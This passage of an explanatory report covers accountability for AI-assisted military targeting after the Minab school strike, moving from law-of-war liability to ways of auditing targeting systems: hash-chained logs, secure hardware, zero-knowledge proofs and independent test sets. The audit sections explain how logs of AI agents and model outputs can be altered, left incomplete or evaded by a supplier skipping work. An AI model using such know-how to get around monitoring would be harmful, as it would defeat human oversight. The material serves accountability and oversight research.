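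Supporters of the cuts argued that the programme was redundant because commanders already have to protect civilians. But Central Command's leaders told Hegseth's staff that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", according to Defense One. The leaders' view deserves weight because they had worked with the specialists and would have had to answer the specialists' questions.

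The centre has also worked on AI tools, including an assistant for analysing where civilians are, which cut the time needed to prepare assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. This could help a small staff before a strike if the assessments are accurate, but after a strike someone still has to interview witnesses and persuade officers to hand over their files.

### What outsiders can find out

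Journalists and monitoring groups can do some of this work without access to secrets. The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new satellite images | When a building's use changed and what the strike destroyed | A wall separated a clinic from the Minab base in about 2024, and it was also hit |
| Video and weapon fragments | The type of weapon and often who fired it | Analysts identified Tomahawk missiles at Minab |
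| Witnesses and relatives | Who died and what they were doing | Al-Rawi's brother identified his remains |
| Medical records | Injuries and their likely cause | The Guardian (2026) used X-rays, photographs and video to investigate a strike in Somalia |

Several kinds of evidence can be very strong together. Iranian state media released the video and photographs of missile parts from Minab, and Iran had an obvious interest in blaming the United States. But several analysts told NPR that the missile in the video did not look like any Iranian one, and a weapons specialist said the United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawks. Satellite images that Iran did not control showed the change at the school.

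The Guardian found that the strike on the Somali town of Jamaame killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. The United States did not accept that any civilians had died, and no official investigation appears to have followed.

None of this evidence can show what AI contributed, because a missile leaves the same crater whether software or an analyst first proposed the target. Outsiders could ask about AI in al-Rawi's case only because Moore had mentioned it in an interview. The Pentagon could make such questions routine by adding a column to its annual casualty report showing whether AI nominated or ranked the target in each incident. The column would reveal little to an enemy, and staff would have to keep enough records to fill it in.

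## Who answers for a wrong target

Legal responsibility for a missile hitting the wrong building is a separate question from why it happened. The state may owe compensation, an officer may face a criminal charge or a reprimand, and a software company may face a lawsuit. These consequences require different kinds of fault, so a strike can be unlawful even if nobody is guilty of a crime.

### Duties before an attack

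Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Australia, Britain, China, France, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but customary law imposes much the same duties on states outside the treaty. Kumar (2026) notes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the United States accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law.

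Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only military objectives. Article 52 of the protocol defines these as objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, this phrase requires attackers to assess what the building is now. If there is doubt about whether a school or a house has a military use, the attacker must presume that it does not. This presumption applies only when there is doubt, and an officer who sees an unqualified label and a high score may not have any.

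Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A wrong record can make this test useless, because if officers believe that a building contains no civilians, they expect no harm, and almost any military advantage will justify the strike.

Under Article 57, both the planners of an attack and the people who order it must make every practicable check that the target is military, and must take constant care to spare civilians. This duty of precaution therefore covers the staff who develop targets as well as the commander who approves them. Whether they fulfil it depends on how carefully they check, regardless of whether the strike hits a school or a real missile store.

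Lawyers disagree about which of these rules the Minab strike broke. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, doubts that it violated distinction if officers honestly believed the building belonged to the naval base. Just Security's analysis calls it a violation on its face, because the building was a school, but adds that the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. Both find a failure of precaution much easier to establish.

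### What "feasible" means when the evidence is hidden

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable given the time, the resources and the military situation. It is hard to argue that getting a recent picture was not feasible for a fixed building in a place that satellites can photograph freely. According to Kumar, Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands interpret the rules as requiring accurate intelligence about protected places before an attack. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, people are instead to decide in good faith on the information available to them at the time. Much then depends on what counts as available. The US government had the 2019 note about the Minab school, but the officers who set the coordinates apparently did not.

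Opaque software makes it harder to decide who answers for a wrong target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that people who cannot see that an output is unreliable cannot meet their legal duties. Taken literally, this would also stop commanders from relying on secret informants, whom they usually cannot question. A more workable test is whether the commander, or someone acting on their behalf, could have checked the claim in another way.

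A commander can often check a model's claim about a target in several ways. If the commander is not cleared to read the source report, a cleared colleague can read it and confirm its date and whether it supports the claim. Staff can also look for evidence that did not pass through the model, or ask for the model's test results on similar targets. If none of this is possible and the target is not urgent, the commander can wait.

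Kumar quotes commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels of command, because a general can order measures that a captain cannot. If an agency keeps the only evidence that a building is a clinic in a compartment that targeting officers cannot access, the commander may have done everything feasible while the state has not.

The duty of precaution can also apply weeks before a strike. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, says that planners choose which data sets a targeting platform uses and can have it flag old data. In Bo's view, failing to set up these functions properly would itself breach the duty.

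Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces cannot use time pressure they created to excuse a lack of checks. This is convincing for planned targets, because the staff chooses how many to attack and when. It is less convincing for an enemy launcher that may fire in five minutes, because the enemy's actions then limit the time available for checks.

### Five kinds of liability

Suppose a commander approves a strike on a building that software has scored 94 out of 100. The score relies on a ten-year-old record, and the building has since become a clinic. In one version, the screen did not show the record's age, and in the other, it displayed a warning that the commander dismissed.

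| Liability | Fault required | Age of record hidden | Warning dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A breach by the state's forces; nobody needs a guilty mind | Likely, if a check was feasible | Very likely |
| War crime | Intent, or recklessness under some case law | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Command responsibility | A superior knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to act | None without an underlying crime | Possible for the commander's superiors |
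| Military discipline (US) | Wilful or negligent failure in a duty | Weak case against the commander | Strong case |
| Supplier liability | Usually negligence or a defective product | Arguable, but courts may bar the claim | Weak |

#### State responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so a victim's government does not have to identify the officer who made the mistake. The state must make full reparation, which can include compensation. It must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) argues that an inquiry should examine all available information, whatever its classification.

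A state's responsibility for a wrong target is hard to enforce because international courts usually need the state's consent to hear a case against it. Rona considers accountability for Minab unlikely. States sometimes pay without admitting fault. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building.

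#### War crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. According to Rona, who helped draft the statute's detailed definitions of crimes, the statute's drafters left out a separate crime of failing to take precautions because they considered the standard too vague. The court also lacks jurisdiction over Minab, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

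Other international law may accept recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as enough for guilt. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. Negligence, such as not noticing the date on a record, is not enough under either approach.

The warning matters because a commander who read it and dismissed it knew of a risk, while one who never learned the record's age was at most careless. A court would still have to ask how great the risk seemed to the commander and whether there was a good reason to take it. The Asser Institute's interview goes further, arguing that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It is reasonable to treat such a failure as evidence, but not every bad check should count as a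 crime.

US law is also disputed. Rona argues that the War Crimes Act makes inadequate precautions a crime because it incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. The rule doesn't list schools, though Rona thinks they could count as buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Just Security's article interprets the act more narrowly and emphasizes its exceptions for collateral damage and lawful attacks. A future administration could prosecute on Rona's theory, since he finds no time limit for war crimes that cause death, but the theory would be hard to defend in court.

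#### Command responsibility

Commanders are responsible for their own decisions. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish those crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if they "should have known" about the crimes, while a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded clear information.

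The doctrine applies only if a person has committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, so the doctrine does not make a general liable merely because a program ranked a clinic as a target. The case against the general would be much stronger if officers repeatedly dismissed warnings in a way that amounted to recklessness, and the general knew and allowed it.

#### Military discipline

Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's legal code, is the most realistic charge for the Minab strike, according to an analysis in Just Security. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. In the analysis's example, an analyst who was supposed to review the target's record every year might be more at fault than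 the commander. But Article 92 does not cover civilian analysts or contractors, who may have maintained the record.

Past punishments have been light. Kumar writes that US personnel faced minimal discipline after American forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, although the military found that some had broken the law of armed conflict. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six over the Belgrade bombing.

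#### Supplier liability

A company could in principle be liable if a design fault in its platform hid the age of a record, but American law makes such claims difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is generally not liable for a design fault if the government approved the design in reasonable detail, the product matched it, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to report known faults.

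Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. An appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Families of people in the clinic would probably face the same obstacle. The government could still use its contract to demand repairs or withhold payment, but that would not compensate the families.

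### The UN mission's findings on Minab

The fullest official legal finding on Minab comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts whom the UN Human Rights Council first appointed in 2022. On 17 September 2026 it reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd, but Central Command denies responsibility for that strike.

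The mission found no evidence of military use at the school and concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. It wrote that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to the Reuters report *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Ynetnews, 2026). The mission therefore considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than negligence. It also said, according to Reuters, that US forces acted on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to journalists blamed an outdated label and did not mention a commander, so the mission's claim about the commander needs further evidence.

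The finding is not legally binding, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, though its evidence could help a court later. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense" and that the State Department gave the findings no credibility.

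Some critics of the strike also found the mission's reasoning thin. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's analysis, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) writes that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

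One difficulty is that lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker does not care what it hits, as Rona wrote in March, and the missile at Minab was apparently aimed at this building. Another is that the mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", while a criminal court would need proof of what a particular person knew. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence could help prove that if investigators confirmed it and linked the warnings to this site. More than 100 US-based experts in international law had been more cautious in April, saying that the strike probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

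### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, even if every fact is known. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. For target nominations, the argument has five premises:

1. People are responsible for harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
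2. Engineers cannot predict every output of a model that has learned from data.
3. Commanders cannot see why the model ranked a building highly, so they cannot foresee that the ranking is wrong.
4. The software cannot be responsible, since it cannot understand blame or suffer punishment.
5. Nobody else had enough control over the outcome.

If all five are true, nobody is responsible for the strike. The argument is strongest for a weapon that chooses its own targets. With decision support, a person can always refuse, although someone with 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence has little real control.

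One reply is that responsibility lies with those who chose, tested and fielded the system, because they could foresee that it would make some mistakes, even if not which ones. If tests show that 2 per cent of target nominations are wrong and officers approve 1,000 without catching any errors, the officials in charge should expect about 20 wrong strikes.

Blame is hard to assign because many people share these decisions. One official delayed a database upgrade, another accepted tests done in the desert, and a third set the number of targets for the day. Each may have made a small mistake, and criminal law rarely adds together small mistakes by different people. Fielding the system may also have been the right choice. If human analysts would have made 50 errors instead of 20, it would be odd to punish the officials for choosing the software, but the families of those killed in the 20 mistaken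 strikes would still want an answer.

Another reply is that the commander knowingly accepts the risk, like the handler in Wood's comparison who lets a combat dog off the leash. This is convincing if the commander has seen the error rate, had time to check and was free to refuse, but weak if the commander's own side has kept the error rate secret or nobody has measured it, because the commander then doesn't know how large the risk is. In that case, blaming the commander may protect the more senior people who made the decision unsafe.

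*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that whatever happens inside the machine, the state remains legally responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon's use. It suggests treating future systems that could change their own rules much like organs of the state. Holding the state responsible could secure compensation, but it would not give any individual a strong reason to be careful.

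The gap is therefore real in some cases but smaller than the argument suggests. An outdated record is a familiar danger, and several people could have prevented the error in the example. If a well-tested model made a new kind of mistake that no careful person could have caught, it might be fair to call the strike an accident and compensate the victims without blaming anyone. A more common practical problem, which Rona warns about, is that people who do not expect to answer for mistakes have less reason to avoid them. An army could reduce this risk by naming one person for each duty, such as checking a record's age or approving a new model.

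### Legal reviews of new weapons

When states study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires them to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews weapons under its own policy.

The disagreement is over whether a program that recommends targets is a weapon, means or method of warfare. A narrow reading excludes it because it only supplies information, like a map. A broader reading includes it because it can change how an army chooses whom to attack. The broader reading is better suited to Maven or Lavender, whose rankings can strongly affect a decision, than to a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A state could decide which programs to include by asking whether its forces use the output to choose what to attack or to estimate the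 expected harm.

The Cove cites work on these questions by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland, and proposes that Australia publish a rule on when a change to a decision-support system requires a new review. Its example of a supplier changing midway is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Reviewing every small update would be slow, but replacing the language model in a targeting platform is a large enough change to justify a new review.

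A legal review would not have revealed that the Minab record was wrong, because reviewers examine the system and its expected use, not every entry in its database. They could, however, approve the system only if it shows the age of each record and blocks old ones.

### Governments, the Red Cross and the UN talks

Governments mostly agree that people must remain responsible for the use of force but describe the human role differently. The United States refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain to "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Cove notes that Australia was not among them and that its published doctrine does not yet define the standard a commander must meet when AI recommends a target. "Appropriate" gives governments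 more room than "meaningful", but neither term establishes how much time or which records a reviewer needs.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. It is more moderate on decision-support tools, accepting that they may help people follow the law. But it wants people to make the legal judgements themselves, with enough time and information to do so.

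States discussed military AI more broadly at informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch urged them to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards such as reliable data, traceable outputs and a pace that people can follow. It also asked them to be transparent immediately about how AI contributes to the use of force. It criticised earlier international declarations for their vague references to "responsible" AI when states already have specific legal duties.

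The moratorium would prevent some wrong strikes, but its wording leaves a large loophole. A government could say that an officer's judgement was the basis for a decision and that the software's ranking was only one input. Other states could not easily test that claim without seeing the secret records.

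## Auditing a system without revealing its data

A government could let outsiders test some claims about a targeting system without showing them its secret records. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues set out an early and detailed plan for doing this with decisions made by software. They argued that publishing a program's source code can help people cheat the system while leaving everyone else unsure how it behaves. An agency can instead keep its rules and data secret and prove that it applied the same rule in every case.

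The method starts with a commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. The agency calculates a short code from a file and gives only the code to an outside body. The code does not reveal the file, but the agency cannot later produce a different file that matches it. If the agency commits in this way to its rule, the data in one case and its decision, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the rule gives that decision for that data without revealing any of the three. The paper uses the US visa lottery as its example.

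| Method | What an outside reviewer sees | Where people use it now |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Hashes, plus any entries the agency discloses | Web security; AI prototypes |
| Secure hardware | A signed statement of which software ran, and its result | Commercial cloud services |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that a particular model produced an output | Research prototypes |
| Independently held test set | Error rates | Civilian tests of face recognition |
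| Aggregate audit | Totals and averages | Yearly surveillance statistics |

No public source shows a military using any of these methods to let outsiders check its target nominations.

### Tamper-evident logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can find a second file with the same one. A log of target nominations could use hashes in five steps:

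1. For each nomination, software collects the inputs, the model version, the output and the reviewer's decision.
2. It adds the hash of the previous entry.
3. It calculates a hash of all this and stores it with the entry.
4. At set times, it sends the latest hash to an outside body, such as a court or an auditor.
5. After a strike, an inquiry recalculates the hashes from the disclosed records and compares the result with the outside body's copy.

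*Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, uses essentially this formula, in which *H* is the hash function, *r* the new record and ‖ means "joined to":

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the example below uses a toy version in which a number stands for each entry's text. Each entry's hash is the last three digits of the sum of the entry's number and 7 times the previous hash. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash. After a strike on the warehouse described in entry 2, an officer deletes that entry's record of a warning the reviewer dismissed, which changes the entry's number from 385 to 150.

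| Entry | Content | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radar station, model 7, approved | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | Warehouse, model 7, warning dismissed, approved | 385, then 150 | 269 | 034 |
| 3 | Bridge, model 7, rejected | 640 | 523 | 878 |
| 4 | Launcher, model 8, approved | 127 | 788 | 273 |

If the officer changes only the text, entry 2 no longer matches the hash stored beside it. If he replaces that hash too, entry 3 still contains the old value, 269. He would have to recalculate every later hash, which is quick for someone who controls the whole database, and the log would then look intact. But the new log ends in 273, and the outside body holds 788. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another design for AI agents, also depends on an outside copy to detect a complete rewrite.

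The outside copy also protects the end of the log. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges that its check accepts an empty log, or one missing its last entries. In the example, the first three entries form a valid log ending in 523, and only the outside body's 788 shows that something is missing. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, sending the outside body a hash once a day would leave up to 340 entries open to undetected changes, while sending one every hour would leave about 14.

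An enemy who obtained a hash could try to guess the entry behind it. If the enemy knew everything except which of a million buildings the entry named, they could hash all million versions in about a second and find the match. Adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. The agency could later claim to have lost that number. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer might then assume the worst about the missing file.

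An inspector can check one file without seeing the whole log. Software can combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. In a log of 1,000 nominations, the inspector then needs the file and ten other hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts its entries and lets an operator disclose them one at a time. It is designed to add less than a millisecond per event, so speed is a weak reason not to keep such a log.

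#### Entries that nobody wrote

A log can be incomplete even if no one has altered it. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal, because the software can protect only the events that reach it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore argues that auditors should compare an AI system's own log with a second record that the system does not write.

For strikes, the second record could be the list of weapons used, which pilots and supply staff keep for their own purposes. If that list shows 1,000 strikes and the nomination log accounts for only 990, inspectors can ask about the other ten. Rejected nominations don't appear on the weapons list, so a staff could still hide how often the software was wrong before anyone fired.

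A targeting log should also show exactly what was approved. In an invented case that Zhao uses for teaching, an AI agent emails a document to a journalist. The agent's own log shows that a user clicked "confirm", but the separate server that grants permission has no approval for that recipient and document. A targeting log should therefore tie each approval to the hash of the exact nomination the commander saw, so that the approval no longer matches if someone later changes the coordinates.

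Zhao proposes that an auditor label each claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The claim that AI played no part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq would probably be undecidable. The auditor would then name the missing record so that the military could start keeping it.

### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's operator normally cannot read. The chip hashes the program it is about to run and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. A reviewer can then check that the approved program ran.

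*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using such chips to test AI models without exposing the model to the auditor or the test data to the developer. The NGA could, for example, test a company's image model on secret pictures without showing the company the pictures or receiving a copy of the model.

Companies already sell related services. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. The paper proposes a similar arrangement for public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications. Like a targeting staff, these bodies must answer for decisions based on confidential files.

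Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that secure hardware only moves trust to the chip's manufacturer, including its keys and built-in software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that manufacturers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attacks. Weak physical protection matters more in a military headquarters than in a commercial data centre. A bank renting a remote computer worries mainly about the cloud company, but a military inspector would be checking the organisation that guards the room and can open the machine. Seals and unannounced visits would help.

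### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the values it learned in training. For each answer, a program then produces a proof that those weights generated the answer from a given prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can check the proof without seeing the weights.

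Until recently these proofs were practical only for small models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, deals with models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. On one H100, a common AI chip, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve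 can prove which AI model really answered you*. Each FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system for models whose weights are already public. Song describes a third system that checks only random parts of the calculation.

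| System | Model | Cost of proving | Important weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | About 72 to 94 times the normal chip time | By default, a proof checks only one token (Solberg) |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the normal time | Would reveal secret weights after about 20,000 proofs |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | By default, can miss a supplier that skips just under half the work |

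For medium-sized models, money is no longer the main obstacle. Proving one request of 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents at public prices and takes 92.5 seconds on one chip. If a staff produced 1,000 target summaries of that length a day, proving them all would cost $64 and take two chips about 13 hours. Secure military computers would cost more, but an inspector could reduce the expense by asking for proofs of only a small random sample.

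A harder problem is that FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a modified model. Companies run their models with rounded decimal arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on different computers, but these proofs need exact whole numbers. Solberg found that 86.3 per cent of the time, the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original. An army that wanted proofs would therefore have to use the modified version in its real work and test that version's accuracy separately.

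Song avoids this by checking samples of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. If a supplier cheats on a share *σ* of the work and the proof checks *k* random parts, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*

If a supplier skipped half the work, ten checks would catch it 99.9 per cent of the time. The design uses 315 by default because a dishonest supplier could keep retrying in private until the randomly chosen checks missed the work it had skipped. Guaranteeing that the supplier skipped no more than a tenth takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the resources for the proof.

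Methods with weaker guarantees can also be much faster. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports a method about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. The method resists many kinds of cheating but does not give the same guarantee as a zero-knowledge proof.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) suggests the most useful application for targeting. A developer proves how well a model did on a test, and users can later check that an output came from the same weights. A commander could then be sure that a targeting score came from the model that passed the test rather than a replacement. The paper covers only small models. An inspector who trusts the system's administrators could get much the same assurance by comparing the hash of the installed model with that of the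 tested one, so proofs are worth using mainly where nobody trusts the people who run the computers.

FlashProve also assumes that the customer knows the prompt. In targeting, the prompt may contain the informant's report, so an uncleared reviewer would need a proof that hides the prompt and the answer too, as Kroll and colleagues originally proposed. Even then, the proof would show only that one particular model had processed its input correctly. It would still be valid if Maven ranked the Minab school highly because a database mislabeled it as a naval base.

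### Test sets in independent hands

A secret test set can measure whether outputs are true if somebody has established the right answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested face recognition this way for years. Companies send in their software, and the institute runs it on photographs the companies cannot see and publishes the error rates.

A cleared body outside the military's chain of command could do the same for targeting models, using old cases where the truth later became known. It would be more independent than the NGA's accreditation scheme.

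Outsiders might suspect the body of dropping difficult cases after a favoured model failed them. To address this, it could publish a hash of the whole test set before testing any model. Years later, once the cases were no longer sensitive, it could release them so that anyone could check them against the hash. This would not show that the cases were representative, which depends on who chose them and which old strikes anyone had investigated.

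### Publishing only totals

In an aggregate audit, inspectors can read the classified files but may publish only totals. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes yearly figures on some kinds of surveillance without naming the people surveilled. The Pentagon's annual casualty report is the closest military equivalent, but it does not cover AI's role.

Totals can still reveal a secret when someone compares them. Suppose an inspector reports in March that informants had supplied intelligence for 14 of 200 strikes, and in April that they had supplied it for 15 of 201. An enemy who knows that the only new strike hit a warehouse now knows to look for an informant there. Publishing totals only once a year or adding a small random number to each one makes such comparisons harder.

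Random changes distort small totals the most. A shift of up to five hardly affects a count of 500 wrong nominations, but it makes a count of three wrong nominations near schools meaningless. For small counts, the inspector could give the exact number to a congressional committee and publish only whether it exceeded a limit.

### How much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only question a system and read its answers. White-box access includes the weights and internal calculations, which lets the auditor search for weaknesses more effectively and retrain the model to see what it can do. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

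Queries alone are a poor way to find rare faults. If a model fails on one input in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Someone who can read the training data or the developer's error reports may know which inputs to try. *Access Denied* (2025) reviews research that identifies insufficient access as the main vulnerability of algorithm audits.

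*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit requires at least black-box access. Queries give direct evidence of how a system behaves, independent of its documentation, and carry less risk than handing over the weights. This is a good reason never to accept documents alone, but it does not show that queries are enough.

For auditors of targeting systems, a model's weights may matter less than the records around it. An auditor who queried Maven about the Minab site might have received a confident answer about a naval base. The weights could have helped explain that answer, but the evidence that it was wrong was in an analyst's 2019 note in a different tool. To find it, the auditor would have needed outside-the-box access across several databases and perhaps several compartments.

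More cleared auditors with full access could find errors in the underlying intelligence, though each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 nominations, 50 have a problem. Someone altered the records of two, an unapproved model produced three, and 45 relied on false or outdated intelligence. Complete logs and proofs could expose the first five but none of the 45. Auditors who thoroughly investigated 100 nominations chosen at random would expect to find about five problems, mostly bad intelligence, and could estimate the total. If each nomination took one auditor a day, five auditors would finish the sample in 20 working days.

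A log would make this kind of audit more trustworthy, because the military could not secretly choose easy cases or alter the files beforehand. Kroll and colleagues describe how to make random choices that neither side controls. The agency and the auditors could each seal a number in a cryptographic commitment, then reveal both numbers. If the numbers were 317 and 842, their sum would be 1,159, and the last three digits would select nomination 159. The auditors would request that file and check its hash against the copy held outside the agency before assessing whether the intelligence was true.
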